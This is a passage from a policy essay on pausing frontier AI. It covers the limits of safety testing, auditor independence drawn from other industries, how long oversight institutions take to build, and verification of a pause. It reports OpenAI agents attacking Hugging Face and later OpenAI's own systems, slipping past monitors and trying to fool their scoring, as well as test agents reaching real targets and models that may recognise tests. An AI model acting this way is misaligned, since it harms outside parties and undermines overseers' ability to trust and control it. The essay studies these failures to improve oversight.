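More access improved the work. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 records that it had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI added a much fuller set. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that sent them, and concluded that the set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good example of verification because the investigators could check that the evidence was complete instead of taking OpenAI's word for it.

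OpenAI and the investigators had agreed not to examine several of the most important questions: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems fell outside the dates they had agreed to cover.

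The investigators could not rerun the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack (OpenAI, 2026). They could study what it did in July but not measure how often it would do the same again. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, searching the training data for similar incidents, and ideally retraining models without parts of that data to see which parts mattered.

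There was also too much material for three people to read, so they relied on AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and often accepted the attacking agents' excuses. METR found no specific lies but could not rule out that the assistants had misled the investigators. The investigation would have been impossible in the time available without the assistants' help. Auditors of larger systems will probably depend on AI even more, and will need a way to check their assistants as well as the model under audit.

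### How far to trust the tests

Supporters of inspection can point to several successes. In November, before the public had access to GPT-6.2 Astra, evaluators showed that it could break into a hardened network. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models, and it did so in a simulation, where nobody was hurt. Even the Hugging Face attack exposed a dangerous tendency in a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI has since improved its monitoring, and METR's findings became more reliable each time it received more data. Supporters therefore see the tests as imperfect but already useful, and think more access, money and practice would fix their faults.

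Supporters of a pause can draw the opposite lesson from many of the same events. OpenAI learned about its agents' tendencies because they attacked another company, and its monitors missed the attack while it was happening. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had also taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. OpenAI reports that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to make the test realistic. At Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models, a configuration mistake let models reach the internet from a supposedly isolated test. A test could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent if a more capable model escaped in this way.

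Hacking is also one of the easier dangers to test, since evaluators can build a realistic network and see whether the model gets in. They cannot ethically let someone try to release a deadly virus with a model's help, so they use harmless substitutes. They also cannot give a model a real opportunity to seize control of the world's computers. For the worst outcomes, they have to infer what a model would do from smaller or artificial cases, and a model seeking such an opportunity would have a reason to behave well until it came.

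The evidence so far supports trusting tests that find a danger, but gives much less reason to trust tests that find none. Testing is still worthwhile, because a company that learns of a danger can act on it, but it can't yet show that a very powerful model is safe. Researchers could run experiments to find out whether that can change.

One test would be a larger version of the hidden-behaviour audits. Auditors would receive a set of frontier models, some with planted faults, without being told which. If they found nearly all the faults and raised few false alarms, even with models trained to conceal them, the case for inspection would be much stronger. If they kept missing well-hidden faults despite full access, supporters of a pause could reasonably say that a clean audit of a powerful model means little.

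Researchers could also check whether predictions based on tests come true. Before a release, evaluators would write down how often they expected each kind of misbehaviour, and outsiders with access to the company's records would later count how often it occurred. Accurate predictions for several models in a row would suggest that test results are a good guide to behaviour in real use, though a serious failure of a kind that evaluators had judged very unlikely would be evidence against this. The method works only for failures common enough to count, so it could never directly confirm that a one-off catastrophe was improbable.

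A third approach is to interfere with a model's ability to recognise tests. Heidari and colleagues altered their models' internal activity to make a situation seem more like a test, and the models then mentioned being tested more often. Altering it to make a situation seem less like a test had no consistent effect, partly because the models rarely mentioned being tested to begin with. If researchers learned to suppress this awareness reliably and the models behaved just as well, people would have more reason to believe the earlier tests. If the models behaved worse, developers would learn before release that the earlier results were too optimistic.

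Researchers would need to repeat each of these experiments as models improve. They plant the faults in such audits themselves, and a fault that arises by accident in a stronger model may be harder to find. The trend across generations may therefore matter more than any single score. If auditors caught 90% of planted faults in one generation of models and 70% in the next, the drop would strengthen the case for pausing before the generation after that, even though 70% might seem respectable on its own.

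## Whether auditors can be independent

Better tests will not help if auditors hide what they find. When an AI company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because the company can hire someone else next year if it dislikes this year's report.

### What honesty costs an auditor

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault that the company would like to keep out of the report. If the auditor reports it, the company leaves and takes F dollars of future fees with it. If the auditor stays silent and someone later exposes the omission, the auditor loses L dollars in fines, lawsuits and departing clients. With a chance of exposure p, an auditor who cares only about money gains by honesty only if

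p × L > F, or p > F/L

If an auditor would lose $2 million in fees by reporting a problem, and would face a $20 million penalty if caught staying silent, the expected penalty exceeds the lost fees only when the chance of being caught is above 10%. At 5%, the expected penalty is $1 million, which is less than the $2 million the auditor keeps by staying silent.

Raising the penalty stops helping once it exceeds what the auditor can pay. An auditor with $5 million in assets cannot pay a $20 million penalty, so the chance of exposure would have to exceed 40% to keep it honest. In AI, the chance of exposure may also be very low, because a fault that an auditor overlooks might do no visible harm for years.

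Most auditors presumably care about more than money. But companies can gradually replace strict auditors with lenient ones, so reports can become more lenient even if no auditor ever slants one. The remedy is to reduce what auditors can lose by being honest, or to make it more likely that someone catches a dishonest one.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that this remedy works comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. The written rules included sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

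In practice, a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. This was often less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors evidently skipped some of them. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and did little more than formally review them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They chose half the plants at random and changed the rules for them in four ways:

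1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the experimenters had assigned at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings. Its staff arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how accurate these back-checks showed them to be.

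The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end, the agency made surprise visits to some of them too, so that the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the plants.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report, a fall of 23 percentage points. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come merely from finding more honest people.

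The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the ordinary variation in the readings. The dirtiest plants cut the most. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, including closure, for readings far above the limit. Honest auditing probably would have changed much less if nobody had been ready to act on the results.

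The experiment tested the four changes together, so we can't separate their effects, although weaker evidence suggests that paying for accuracy itself helped. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. The main difficulty for AI is the back-check, because two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company's safety team is free to object to a release, whereas a second inspector can measure the same chimney a fortnight later.

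### Enron, the rating agencies and Boeing

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had little reason to risk its existence for one client, but the Houston partners who handled the account depended on it far more. An auditor's independence therefore depends on how much the people who write the report rely on the client's fees. Even a large, respectable firm can have a local office that relies heavily on one client.

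Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to companies they audited and created the accounting oversight board that Brundage and colleagues want to imitate. There is some evidence that the board's inspections of auditors helped. Several countries refused to admit its inspectors, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States by whether the board could inspect them. He reported in 2016 that those open to inspection disclosed more weaknesses in their clients' controls and warned more often that a client might fail.

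The problem persisted. In 2023 the board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected, though it deliberately picks riskier ones. Staff at KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, had earlier obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and back-checks work much less well when auditors know which audits will be checked. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

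The credit rating agencies had a different weakness, which was that the banks whose securities they rated could choose among them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that created mortgage securities could take its business to the agency willing to rate them most highly. An official American inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Too much optimism about house prices explains part of this. But Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

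In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to securities, but the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, ordered only a study, and issuers still choose their own agencies. The Act also made the agencies easier to sue. A 2015 study of corporate bond ratings by Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found no sign that ratings had become more accurate after the Act. The agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings. Penalizing auditors only for leniency can lead them to warn about everything, which in AI would make a real alarm harder to notice.

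The Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX for the FAA earned no audit fee, but Boeing controlled their careers. The FAA also relied on Boeing for information. In a 2021 settlement, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software involved in the plane's two fatal crashes. A regulator that delegates its inspections needs enough knowledge to notice when the information it receives is wrong.

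A 2020 law gave the FAA a say in which Boeing employees could represent it and forbade managers to interfere with them. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs.

The Gujarat experiment went further than any of these reforms. When Duflo and colleagues published its results in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

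### The terms at Anthropic

Independence is a more acute question for embedded evaluators, because they depend on the company for office space and system access as well as information. In its October 2026 update, Anthropic said that evaluators should be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and office space, and can use internal tools with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Under the arrangement, METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them.

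However, Anthropic can require redactions within categories that it set in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. The categories Amodei named in September cover security-sensitive, legally privileged and proprietary information. Krywko reported him as saying that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether its own conclusions depended heavily on the redacted material.

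METR takes no payment for the work. It does accept free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

These terms were first seriously tested in November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and conducted about 15 interviews. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, which an evaluator eager to please Anthropic could easily have left out.

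Anthropic's redactions are less encouraging, because readers cannot judge for themselves the key evidence it removed, much of which had several plausible interpretations. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The speed limits that Amodei proposes would look much less urgent at 1.3 times than at 3 times.

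Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything it liked. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the three reviewers had seen only its internal risk report, so it had less to protect. The right to publish therefore matters more as evaluators get deeper access, and a company's restraint with a shallow review is a poor guide to how it will treat a more thorough one.

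The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that private access can replace published evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. If so, evaluators are exercising judgement more than checking facts, and other researchers need to see the evidence to develop better standards. Anthropic answers that publishing some of the evidence would help competitors move faster. Both concerns are reasonable, which is a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic decide what to redact.

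### Friends at work

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, thinks embedded evaluators will become too friendly with the people they judge. He told Krywko that they get a badge and a desk and enjoy the staff drinks on Friday night, until the employees are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also said that a company whose first proposal includes a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

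Apollo Research, which wants to be an embedded evaluator, replies that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Chiodo's own view that auditors mainly need access to people also supports embedding, since an auditor who talks to engineers every week is unlikely to remain a stranger to them.

The Gujarat results give some hope that good incentives can outweigh loyalty to a client, because the same auditors reported more truthfully when the rules changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, and nobody has run a comparable experiment with inspectors who work for months in the same office as the staff they inspect. An AI company could reduce the risk of evaluators becoming loyal to its staff by rotating the evaluators, or by having colleagues of theirs who never enter the building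 write the final report.

Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, thinks METR was too close to Anthropic from the start. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, that Anthropic could dismiss it at any time, and that free model use is worth money even if METR never sells it.

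Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving had funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along but admits to having no proof.

The disclosed ties would probably trouble an accounting regulator. They do not show that METR has softened a report, and the November review, published after Gyges wrote, is evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic on an important point. But METR has not yet faced the hardest test of its independence, which is publishing a finding that would force Anthropic to withhold a valuable model.

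### The example of bank examiners

Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks alongside the employees. This lets supervisors see how a bank makes decisions instead of relying on an annual report. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found in 2020 that American banks that received more attention from supervisors held safer loans and did not grow more slowly or earn less. They did the research at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks, but other economists can check their methods.

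Overseers with access to a company may still not act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

The comparison also leaves out what gives a bank examiner authority. Examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot send them away. Their agencies can fine a bank or restrict its business. American law also bars senior examiners from joining a bank they have overseen until a year after they leave the agency. METR has none of these powers, and Anthropic gives it access voluntarily. In terms of the inequality at the start, METR has no fees to lose, but it could lose its access, which may be worth more to an evaluator than fees.

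### Who pays

METR lives mainly on donations. This removes the ordinary fee but leaves the free model use and whatever influence its donors have.

AVERI has less at stake in any single report because it mostly writes standards instead of auditing companies. In January 2026, it was trying to raise $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years, according to Fortune. Coefficient Giving is among its funders too. AVERI said its donors from frontier AI companies were not executives. The AI Underwriting Company, another funder, could profit if AVERI makes audits common, because auditors would check compliance with the company's standards. This funding is a reason to scrutinize AVERI's recommendations about insurance, but it gives AVERI little reason to go easy on a particular model.

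Taxpayers fund the British and American government institutes, so the institutes do not need money from AI companies. They still need the companies' cooperation, because neither institute can require a company to provide a model. The politicians who oversee them may also want to attract AI investment or avoid embarrassing a leading domestic company.

Accenture, a consulting firm that is also evaluating Anthropic, is closest to the old Gujarat system because Anthropic pays it directly. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI, so a damning report on Claude could hurt its own sales. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over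 five years in building capacity for such work. That could produce many more skilled evaluators than donations would, but it could also give Accenture much more to lose than METR if its relationship with Anthropic worsens.

Anthropic agrees that pooled or government money would be better, and says it is paying evaluators directly because neither source exists yet. A pool would not be hard to design. Each developer could pay a fee based on its spending on AI research, and an outside body could hire the evaluators at a fixed rate. The developers would still pay for the audits, but none could reward or punish its own auditor.

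### What a sound scheme would contain

The evidence from other industries supports several rules, and AI has adopted them unevenly.

| Rule | Where the evidence comes from | Who has it in AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company chooses the auditor | Gujarat, rating agencies | The European Commission can appoint its own experts. The White House accord and the Illinois law leave the choice to companies |
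| The company does not pay the auditor directly | Gujarat, Enron | Government institutes, and METR apart from free model use |
| Someone repeats a random part of the auditor's work without warning | Gujarat, accounting inspections | Nobody |
| The auditor's pay or licence depends on accuracy | Gujarat | Nobody; the FRONTIER bill would license verifiers |
| The company cannot dismiss the inspector or damage their career | Boeing, bank examiners | Public officials, though the British and American institutes still need companies' consent to test |
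| A public body can act on a bad report | Gujarat | The European Commission |

METR's freedom from a veto at Anthropic is valuable too, but nobody has yet tested by experiment how much such a right improves reports.

The most conspicuous gap is the lack of random back-checks, in which a second team repeats a randomly chosen part of an evaluator's work. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has noted that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights. The second team would therefore often need to work inside the company as well. Anthropic already has several evaluators and could let one back-check another. Back-checks would suit tests of hacking ability better than judgements about management.

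A regulator can also check auditors without repeating their work. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could do this by secretly including a model with a planted fault among the real ones. An auditor who missed the fault might be careless, dishonest or lacking good methods, and the regulator would need several trials to tell which. But auditors could no longer assume that a lenient report would go unnoticed until a disaster.

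Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence, according to EconoTimes. The proposal would greatly improve on the present terms if it let an outside body choose the evaluators and settle disputes over redactions. Public funding alone would still let Anthropic pick its evaluators and decide how much of their evidence the public sees.

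## Whether the institutions can be built in time

Good tests and independent auditors are of little use if they arrive after the models they were meant to check. In June 2026 Amodei worried that governments' first moves on AI were "at least a year out of step" with its progress. The history of other institutions gives some idea of how long catching up could take.

### How long inspectors take to start work

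Congress moved quickly to create the American audit regulator, passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously in July 2002, while the Enron scandal was fresh. The Securities and Exchange Commission appointed the members of the new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) that October, and the board opened in January 2003. According to the PCAOB's *The First 500 Days*, fieldwork for the first full inspections began around May 2004, 22 months after the Act passed.

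The PCAOB could draw on an established profession. Its inspectors averaged 12 years of auditing experience, and it adopted the profession's existing standards while it wrote its own. An AI regulator would have few experienced auditors to hire and no comparable standards to borrow. Even so, the PCAOB fell behind. It had hoped to inspect the four largest accounting firms and about 150 others in 2004, but it completed only 99 inspections. Compliance Week calculated that this was about a third of the yearly number needed to inspect every eligible firm within three years.

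But the PCAOB did useful work before its full programme was in place. In 2003 it carried out limited inspections of the four largest firms, which audited more than 78% of American public companies. At least 20 companies corrected their accounts as a result, according to a later PCAOB speech. Frontier AI is also concentrated in a few companies, so inspectors could begin with rough checks of the leading ones.

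Britain's AISI started faster. Ministers launched it in November 2023, and its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) reported two dozen researchers by February. In May it published its first test results, for five models. It had a head start because it grew out of a taskforce that ministers had announced in April 2023. The five models were already in public use, so these tests could not have prevented a dangerous release.

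The European Commission published its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The draft hardly dealt with general-purpose models, and legislators had to add rules for them after ChatGPT appeared. They adopted the Act in May 2024, and the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from August 2026, more than five years after the first draft.

AI companies work on a much shorter cycle. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and outsiders were testing GPT-6.2 Astra by November. New models come out even more often when all developers are counted. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reports that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, or over one a month during its first two years of testing.

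The table compares the three build times with the progress AI could make in the same time. The last column uses AISI's 2025 finding, reported by DIGIT, that the length of some hacking tasks that models can do alone doubles about every eight months. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of 2^(t/8) over t months.

| Institution | From | To | Time | New models from one company, at one every two months | Growth in length of hacking tasks |
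|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Launch, November 2023 | First published model tests, May 2024 | 6 months | 3 | 1.7 times |
| US audit regulator | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 2002 | First full inspections, May 2004 | 22 months | 11 | 6.7 times |
| EU AI Act | Adoption, May 2024 | Enforcement for general-purpose models, August 2026 | 26 months | 13 | 9.5 times |

The growth figures may be too low, because AISI made its estimate before the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer of 2026.

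Governments can set up an institution quickly if it has no power over companies. AISI needed no legislation because developers take part voluntarily, whereas European legislators spent years negotiating rules that companies must obey. The United States has not yet passed such a law. If the new Congress passed the SAFE AI bill in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until mid-2028. Amodei fears that a swarm of agents may be able to take over the internet before then, by September 2027 at the latest.

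### How many people the work needs

AISI now has over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million in October.

Its American counterpart, CAISI (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), is in much worse shape. It receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This is about an eighth of AISI's budget, which must therefore be around $80 million. Both budgets are smaller than the PCAOB's in 2004, which was about $103 million before adjusting for inflation. CAISI has also lost staff, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its leaders had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could let politicians alter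 or suppress its findings.

The European Commission said in 2024 that its AI Office would employ more than 140 people, but only one of the office's five units specialises in AI safety. Outside government, METR has about 35 employees, and AVERI was raising money to employ 14. Much of the money for inspection comes from Anthropic, which is itself under inspection. It plans to spend $200 million a year or more with Accenture, at least 20 times the American centre's budget.

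Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team is large enough only if it has a counterpart for every role on the development team, because auditors cannot examine work that none of them knows how to do. This rule is demanding, but it does not require equal numbers, since one auditor could examine the work of many engineers who do the same job.

For a rough estimate, suppose that eight companies need auditing, that each has 30 distinct roles that affect safety, from cleaning training data to protecting the weights, and that each role needs two full-time auditors so that they can check each other's work. That makes 8 × 30 × 2, or 480 auditors. AVERI's target of $13 million for 14 people over two years is about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, 480 auditors would cost about $223 million a year. The other rows show how much the estimate depends on the assumptions.

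| Estimate | Roles | Auditors per role | Companies | Total auditors | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 1 | 5 | 100 | $46 million |
| Middle | 30 | 2 | 8 | 480 | $223 million |
| High | 50 | 3 | 12 | 1,800 | $836 million |

Meeting the middle estimate would probably require all of the few hundred people who did outside safety assessments full time in January 2026, leaving nobody to work for governments or develop better tests.

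Chiodo's rule also implies a team of 60 at each company, costing about $28 million a year. Brundage and colleagues expected their most thorough audits to cost only several million dollars a year, enough for perhaps ten people. METR has six people with access at Anthropic. Either Chiodo's rule is stricter than it needs to be or the usual plans for audits are much too small.

The rule is probably too strict if auditors can call in specialists for short periods, as financial auditors do. If each specialist covered four companies a year, the middle estimate would fall to 120 people. But those specialists would learn the secrets of four rivals, so companies might refuse to admit them.

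More money would not produce experienced auditors immediately. In October 2004 the PCAOB expected to have 300 staff by the end of the year, but it fell short and had to cut its budget for 2005, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Falls Short on Recruitment Goals, Revises Budget*. An AI inspectorate would have a harder time hiring, because AI companies pay very well for the skills it would need.

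Companies could fill part of the gap with internal auditors, who have access and know the systems. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that this carries less risk of leaks than hiring outsiders but raises more concerns about independence. Frequent audits also keep the findings current but interrupt developers and safety staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a shared body to accredit and fund outside evaluators. This would make it easier for new evaluators to enter the field, but someone would have to set up the clearinghouse first.

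### How far AI can do the auditing

AI can already do some of an auditor's work. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on AI assistants because there were 70,000 messages and files to read, which would take a person about 29 working weeks at one a minute. Such assistants can also repeat a company's tests, search its code and compare its usage records with its monitoring records.

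Auditors can check some of this work by sampling. Suppose an assistant clears nearly all of the 70,000 messages, and an auditor spends five hours rereading 300 of the cleared ones, chosen at random. If the auditor finds no mistakes, then by the 3/n rule the assistant was probably wrong about no more than about 1% of the messages it cleared. Sampling works well for common errors, but 1% of 70,000 is still 700 messages, and a sample would probably miss important evidence carefully hidden in one of them.

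AI will also speed up some parts of an audit much more than others. Suppose half of the work is interviews and difficult judgements that AI cannot speed up. Even if AI did the other half instantly, the audit would still take half as long as before. In general, if a fraction s of the work cannot go faster, AI can make the whole audit at most 1/s times as fast. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, so a twofold gain would only let auditors keep up. AI also helps least with the interviews that Chiodo considers essential.

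Relying on AI also makes auditors dependent on its developers. The best assistants usually come from the companies auditors are examining. A company could withdraw access, or read the auditors' questions and learn what they suspect. A model from the same family as the one under audit might also share its blind spots or accept its excuses, as the Hugging Face investigators' assistants often did.

Using a rival's model would reduce the last problem, but auditors might have to send one company's secrets to another's servers. Models with downloadable weights would avoid this, because auditors can run them on their own computers, but they may be less capable. Whichever model they use, auditors could plant known problems in the evidence and stop using an assistant that kept failing to report them, though a clever enough assistant might recognise which problems were planted.

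### What researchers would do with more time

If AI is moving too fast for the institutions, slowing it down could help, but Amodei thinks the value of a delay depends on how people would use it. In his September essay, he compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

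In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose made a broader case against a pause, arguing that alignment depends on feedback. People rarely get a complex system right the first time, so researchers have to build one, see how it misbehaves and correct it. A pause would force them to keep testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well.

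Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a kind of natural experiment. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, worked mostly on theory and, in Belrose's view, achieved little. Many later advances in alignment also made models more useful. Training on people's ratings of answers, for example, made models better behaved and better at following instructions. Stopping work on capabilities without also holding back alignment would therefore be difficult. Belrose preferred gradual progress, in which researchers could use each well-tested generation of models to help align the next.

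This optimism rests partly on a comparison with raising children. Parents cannot see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, but developers can read and change every weight in a neural network. Training can therefore correct bad behaviour directly. But training corrects only the behaviour that scores badly, and a model may learn to fool the scoring program, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to do.

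Belrose's argument is weaker now than in 2023, because researchers have plenty to learn from current models. The more thorough investigation of the Hugging Face attack that METR described, for example, would use models and data that already exist. The years before GPT-3 are also a poor guide to a pause today, because researchers would now have powerful models to study during a pause.

Feedback can also fail because the next model arrives too soon. METR's November review of automated research at Anthropic covered models from mid-July. A company that releases a new model every two months could release two more before receiving such a review. Researchers might publish a good explanation of a model's fault only after the company had trained that model's successors in the same way.

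Belrose still has a strong argument against a very long pause. Some faults may appear only in models much more capable than today's, and methods that control current models may not work on stronger ones. Researchers would eventually learn less from each extra year with the same models, though nobody knows when. Supporters of an indefinite pause accept this drawback because they do not want to learn from a model that people might be unable to switch off. Pacing, or Karnofsky's proposal of small steps with a pause after each, would keep some of the feedback while giving researchers longer to use it.

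### Whether institutions must come before a pause

David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, thinks a pause cannot substitute for governance because a pause needs governance to work. In the 2023 debate, Manheim said that companies facing a six-month halt would keep building data centres, preparing data and improving their techniques. They could combine these advances in much larger models when the halt ended. If regulators might refuse permission for the next model, companies would have less reason to prepare for it. Manheim therefore wanted a global oversight system first, which could enforce a longer halt.

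A temporary pause might also make it harder to persuade governments to act again. If progress slowed, officials would see less new evidence of danger. When the pause ended, capabilities might jump before governments could respond, since they usually take years to react unless they have plans ready. Manheim illustrated the trade-off with invented odds of controlling AI, 50% with three years of steady progress and 10% with a two-year pause followed by a rushed 18 months. People who expect disaster on either path would choose the second because it lasts six months longer.

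A supporter of a long pause replied that even if a two-year pause delayed dangerous AI by only six months, governments would have six more months to act, and a first pause might make a longer one easier to imagine. Six months was enough for Britain to launch an institute and publish some tests, but it is much less than the PCAOB needed to begin full inspections.

Manheim's argument applies best to a worldwide halt, because each country would need a way to check the others. A national halt would need fewer new institutions, since officials already know which few companies to stop. The Sanders and Casar bill would stop development first and build the regulator during the pause. This could work if existing agencies and courts could enforce the halt, but the pause would not make the regulator open any sooner unless Congress also paid for it and officials began hiring.

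### What a delay would and would not help

Time is only one of the things that the work lacks.

| Work | What it mainly needs | Whether a delay would help |
|---|---|---|
| Checking companies' claims about current models | Access to staff, models and records | A little; companies could grant access now |
| Hiring and training evaluators | Money, then time to gain experience | Yes, if funding starts early |
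| Writing audit standards and keeping them current | Trial audits and a permanent body to revise the rules | Yes, if companies admit the auditors |
| Making tamper-evident records of what chips do | Money for research, then trials on large systems | Yes |
| Finding out why current models cheat | Training data, computing power and researchers' time | Yes, considerably |
| Passing a law that can stop a dangerous model | Political agreement | Only if legislators use the time |
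| Learning whether safety methods work on much stronger models | Stronger models | No; a long pause would hold this up |

Companies could grant more access, and governments could provide more money, without slowing development. With both, a year's delay would give evaluators time to run trial audits and investigate the July attack properly. A year would probably be too short to pass a federal law and open a regulator, since the PCAOB needed 22 months after its law passed.

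## Whether a pause can be agreed, checked and ended

A pause would give evaluators and legislators more time only if rival developers stopped too. In its June warning, Anthropic wrote that well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need to "verify that the others have actually stopped" (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Governments would then need a safe way to let development resume.

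### Why two rivals may both keep going

Suppose the United States and China must each choose whether to pause. The scores below are invented and run from 0 (worst) to 4 (best), with the American score first.

| | China pauses | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China pauses, the United States scores 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If China continues, the United States scores 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. It does better by continuing in both cases, and so does China. So both continue and score 1, although each would score 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

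Verification changes the scores. Suppose each country has a probability d of detecting secret work by the other, early enough to resume before it falls behind. If it catches the cheat, both countries race again and the cheat scores 1. Otherwise the cheat scores 4. A cheat can therefore expect

d × 1 + (1 − d) × 4 = 4 − 3d

An honest pause scores 3, so cheating no longer pays once d is above one-third. If d is 90%, the table becomes:

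| | China pauses | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.3 |
| **US cheats** | 1.3, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

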